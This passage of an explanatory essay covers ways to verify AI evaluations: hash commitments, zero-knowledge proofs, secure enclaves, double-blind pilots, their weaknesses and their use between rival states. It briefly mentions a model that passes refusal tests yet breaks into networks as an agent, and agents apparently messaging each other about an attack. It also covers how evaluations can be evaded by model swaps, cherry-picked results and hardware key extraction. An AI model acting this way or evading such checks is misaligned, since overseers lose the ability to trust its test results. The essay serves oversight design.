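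A hash function is a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

Suppose a developer publishes three fingerprints on 1 March, one for each paragraph of a very short report. The values here are invented and abbreviated:

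| Paragraph | Random data | Published fingerprint | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran 40 tests for biological weapons risk." | 5d07… | a91c… | Text and random data |
| "The model scored 83 out of 100." | e2b8… | 07fe… | Fingerprint only |
| "We added a filter before release." | 19c4… | d360… | Text and random data |

Anyone can hash the first paragraph with its random data and check that the result is a91c. If the developer had later changed 40 tests to 60, the result would not match. The regulator receives all the text and random data, so it can check all three paragraphs and knows which sentence the public is missing. If a court orders the developer to release that sentence in 2028, the public can confirm that it is the original.

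The random data protects passages that are short or easy to guess. Without it, an outsider could write out the second paragraph with every score from 0 to 100, fingerprint all 101 versions and see which one matched. A laptop could do this in well under a second. If the developer adds 128 random bits, the outsider has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations for each score. Every paragraph needs its own random data, because the developer has to publish that data along with the paragraph.

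This method requires almost no resources, and regulators could require it now. But the developer could commit to a false report, or commit to several versions and later reveal the most flattering one. A regulator could prevent the second by keeping a public register that accepts only one set of fingerprints for each report.

### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

Evaluators often want to hide their test questions from developers, and developers want to hide their model weights from evaluators. The weights are expensive to produce, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that companies increasingly treat protecting them as a matter of national security.

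One purely mathematical solution is for the developer to publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. This hides the weights, but the developer normally still sees the questions. Hiding the questions too would require running the model on encrypted text, which is much slower.

Proofs also take a lot of computing time. Marleau and colleagues estimated that it could take hours or days just to prove that someone knows the text behind a given fingerprint. Methods have improved greatly since then. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reports that its system can prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That might be acceptable for a few important answers, but a safety test can involve thousands of answers from a much larger model.

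Secure hardware is faster. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the company running the computer should not be able to read it. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. An evaluation then works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run the test.
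2. One of them starts the enclave, and both check the signed fingerprint against the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they chose beforehand.
5. The enclave shuts down and erases everything.

The software itself may contain trade secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data outside.

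In 2024 OpenMined piloted a secure enclave for AI evaluation with the UK's AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 71 seconds. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it did not protect any real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

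*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a more serious trial, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, without seeing its weights. AVERI used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and the Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content.

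The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives no test scores. It cites a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that the protection adds less than 5 per cent to computing costs, but the pilot did not measure this. The report identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, which is consistent with the timings from 2024.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running, and some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not limited to approved operations. AVERI knew about this code and accepted the arrangement.

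Physical access to the server is another concern. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract keys that Intel's secure chips use to prove they are genuine. Google's pilot relied partly on Intel's technology. There is no sign that Google attempted such an attack, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions would be safer using a data centre that the developer does not control.

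The largest models create further problems because they run on many chips at once. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

### What a proof cannot establish

An enclave can prove that a particular model took a particular test, but not that the test covered the relevant risks. A model might refuse every harmful request in a set of questions and still break into a company's network when it works as an agent. Hiding the questions makes a bad test harder to notice, and a developer that never sees them cannot point out faulty ones or use its model's failures to improve the safeguards. Evaluators could give the developer the questions its model failed and write new ones for the next test.

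The developer might also submit one model for testing and use another. Comparing the two models' fingerprints would expose this, as long as the servers that run the product also use secure hardware. A Microsoft cloud service already publishes which versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test. Models the developer uses internally would also have to run on such servers, or the developer could leave them out of the comparison.

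Proofs about individual tests do not reveal what else the developer has found. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. An enclave could have certified that score as genuine, and readers would still have been misled. To prevent this, developers would have to register every test before running it, and a regulator would need the power to search for unregistered ones.

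Someone also has to think of the claim to be proved. Before the Hugging Face breach, few people would have asked OpenAI to prove that its agents were not sending one another messages about an attack. Evaluators with broad access can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about, so proofs are better suited to confirming specific promises than to replacing evaluators.

### Where rival states could use these methods

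Rival governments have even less reason than companies to trust each other's word or share an intermediary. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want states to be able to halt dangerous AI development together, but they list how to monitor known computing facilities as an open research question.

Commitments are probably the easiest method for rival states to adopt, because anyone can run a hash function on their own equipment. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each could publish hashes of its training records as it created them, then reveal a few records that the other side chose at random. Neither could rewrite its records after an accusation, but either could have falsified them from the start. To detect this, inspectors could visit declared data centres under managed access and check some of the records against the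 machines.

The two governments could also test whether each other's models help with biological weapons, since neither wants terrorists to get that help. In theory, a secure enclave would let each side hide its model and its weapons questions from the other. But Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the leading secure chips, are all American, and China could not be sure they would refuse to help the US government. Running the test on both countries' chips would make the results harder to fake, but would give each country's chip makers a chance to steal the other's secrets. The designers of the warhead test avoided electronic detectors partly because of fears like these. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI models.

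None of these methods would reveal a data centre that a state had not declared. To find one, governments would still need satellite images, records of chip sales and spies.
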